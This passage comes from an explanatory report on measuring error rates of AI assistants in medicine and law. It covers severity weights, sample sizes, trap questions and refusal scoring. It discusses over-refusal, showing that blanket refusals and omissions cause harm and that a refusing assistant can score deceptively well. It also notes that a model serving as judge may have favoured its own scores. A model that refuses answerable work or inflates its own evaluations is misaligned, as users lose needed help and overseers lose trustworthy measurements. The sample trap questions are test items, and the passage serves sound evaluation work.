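Weighting errors by severity turns the grades into a single number. Suppose two medical assistants each make 1,000 claims and get 950 right. The first gets 50 background facts wrong, such as the year a drug was approved, while the second gives 50 dangerously wrong doses. Each background error counts as 1, and the table shows each assistant's total for different weights on a wrong dose.

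| Assistant | Claims right | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 8 | Weight 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 50 background errors | 95% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second: 50 wrong doses | 95% | 50 | 150 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Second after an update: 10 wrong doses | 99% | 10 | 30 | 80 | 240 |

Before the update, the first assistant ranks higher if a wrong dose is given any weight above 1, meaning it counts as more than one background error. After the update, the second assistant gets 99% of its claims right, and the ranking depends on the weight. The second assistant ranks higher at a weight of 3, the two tie at 5, and the first ranks higher at 8.

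NOHARM gives weights of 1, 8 and 24 to mild, moderate and severe harm. The researchers tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Other scales imply very different ratios. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which grades errors on general questions from 0 to 4, gives 2 to the wrong year for a major event and 3 to the wrong law in a legal answer. Averaging those grades would make the wrong law only one and a half times as serious as the wrong year.

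Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend fixing the weights before the test and reporting how the results change under other weights. It would be even more useful to publish the number of errors at each grade, as in the first column of the table, so that a hospital can apply its own weights. The grade should also depend on the particular error, not just its subject. For example, a methotrexate dose that is slightly too low is much less dangerous than a weekly dose given daily.

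### How many questions are enough?

If an assistant answers 100 questions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 100 questions is 0.97 to the power 100, or just under 5%, which is the usual cutoff for ruling a value out. The general formula is called the rule of three:

highest plausible rate = 3 / number of questions

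The table gives slightly more exact values for a few sizes of test.

| Questions with no serious error | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Asgari and colleagues report that changes to one set of prompts "eliminated major omissions completely", from 61 to none. The final version produced only 25 notes, so as many as one note in nine could still contain a major omission. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often tests for harmful content would miss a rare failure. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 313 prompts will miss the problem 73% of the time.

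When a test does find errors, the usual margin on either side of the measured rate p, from n questions, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate on Magesh and colleagues' 202 questions, this gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 22%.

The formula works badly for small tests and rare errors. With no errors, it gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. On 100 questions, the Wilson interval is 89% to 98% for a score of 95%, and 86% to 97% for a score of 93%.

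A test with 100 questions can't distinguish 95% from 93%, the scores of Butler and Butler's two best legal systems. Comparing the systems question by question doesn't help. At best, the first system got two questions right that the second got wrong, and they matched on the rest. If two equally accurate systems differed on two questions, the same system would be right on both half the time by chance. With separate sets of questions, a tester would need about 2,200 per system for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

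Similar questions add less information to a test than unrelated ones. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but 1,000 of them are variants of the original 100 cases, and a system that fails on a case tends to fail on its variants. Given the correlations the researchers report (0.5 to 0.85), the 1,100 items contain about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases. The researchers account for this in their uncertainty intervals. Many other benchmark reports don't present uncertainty properly, as NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes.

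### Questions that provoke costly errors

Testers can find more errors by choosing questions that are likely to cause them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that three small models' mistakes on math problems clustered in certain kinds of problem, so targeted sampling could measure rare failures with fewer questions. In professional work, experts often know in advance where the harmful mistakes are. The table gives examples of questions designed to trigger them.

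| Trap | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | What daily dose of methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis? | Patients take it weekly |
| Superseded rule | Does the "undue burden" test still apply to US abortion restrictions? | No, *Dobbs* replaced it |
| Rule for a slightly different case | I lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Do I have 30 days to appeal? | No, 60 days |
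| Missing fact | How many HARQ processes can a phone run per cell? | Ask for the release, or give the limit for each |
| No answer in the documents | Any question whose gold passages the tester has removed | The documents don't contain the answer |

The appeal question comes from Taranukhin and Shwartz. The 30-day rule is real, so an assistant that cites it would pass a check that the source exists and is on topic. But the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who wrongly believes they have only 30 days may give up a right to appeal that they still have, and the reverse mistake would make them miss the deadline.

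Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each trap with a nearly identical question that has a different answer. If the opponent is a private company, 30 days is correct. An assistant that replies "60 days" to both questions, or refuses both, fails at least one. Testers can do the same with missing passages by asking a question once with the gold passage in the collection and once without it. For the second test, they also have to remove every other passage that contains the answer, which is difficult when the collection repeats the same information in many places.

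### Scoring refusals

If only false answers count against an assistant, one that refuses every question gets a perfect score. If refusals count the same as false answers, guessing costs nothing and the assistant may as well always guess. A better rule gives a correct answer 1 point and a refusal 0, and takes away c points for a wrong answer. An assistant with a probability p of being right then gains p − c(1 − p) points on average by answering, so answering is worthwhile only when

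p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. If c is 1, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If c is 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The penalty can depend on the harm an error could do, so it could be low for a question about a drug's history and high for one about its dose.

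Refusing can also do harm, so it shouldn't always score 0. In NOHARM, an assistant that recommended nothing at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions and harm from wrong advice separately. GPT-5.2 caused less harm than Claude Opus through wrong advice (0.09 against 0.16) but more through omissions (1.13 against 0.79), so a test of wrong advice alone would have favored GPT-5.2. Claude Opus was also the judge, which may have helped its scores.

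An assistant should decline a question when the documents contain no answer and otherwise try to answer it. Testers should therefore report both the share of unanswerable questions that it declined and the share of answerable ones that it answered. Many good responses fall between a refusal and a full answer. If a person asks for a filing deadline without naming the court, for example, the assistant can still explain the general steps and ask which court it is. Taranukhin and Shwartz would give such a response full credit and limit the credit for a blanket refusal when a narrower answer was possible.

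### From trap questions to daily use

An error rate on trap questions says little about the rate in daily use, because it depends on how many traps the tester included. Suppose two assistants have these error rates:

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trap questions | 30% | 20% |
| Ordinary questions | 2% | 4% |
| Test with half trap questions | 16% | 12% |
| Daily use with 5% trap questions | 3.4% | 4.8% |

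The second assistant scores higher on the test but does worse in daily use. The two would do equally well in daily use if one real question in six were a trap. Testers should therefore report scores for trap questions and ordinary questions separately. A hospital or law firm can estimate its own mix by having an expert sort a random sample of the questions its staff have asked.

Even that estimate would be a rate of errors, not of injuries or lost cases, because professionals catch some mistakes and fill in some omissions. They can also discard good advice. In the NOHARM study, doctors' plans improved when they had access to GPT-5.4, but often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had made.
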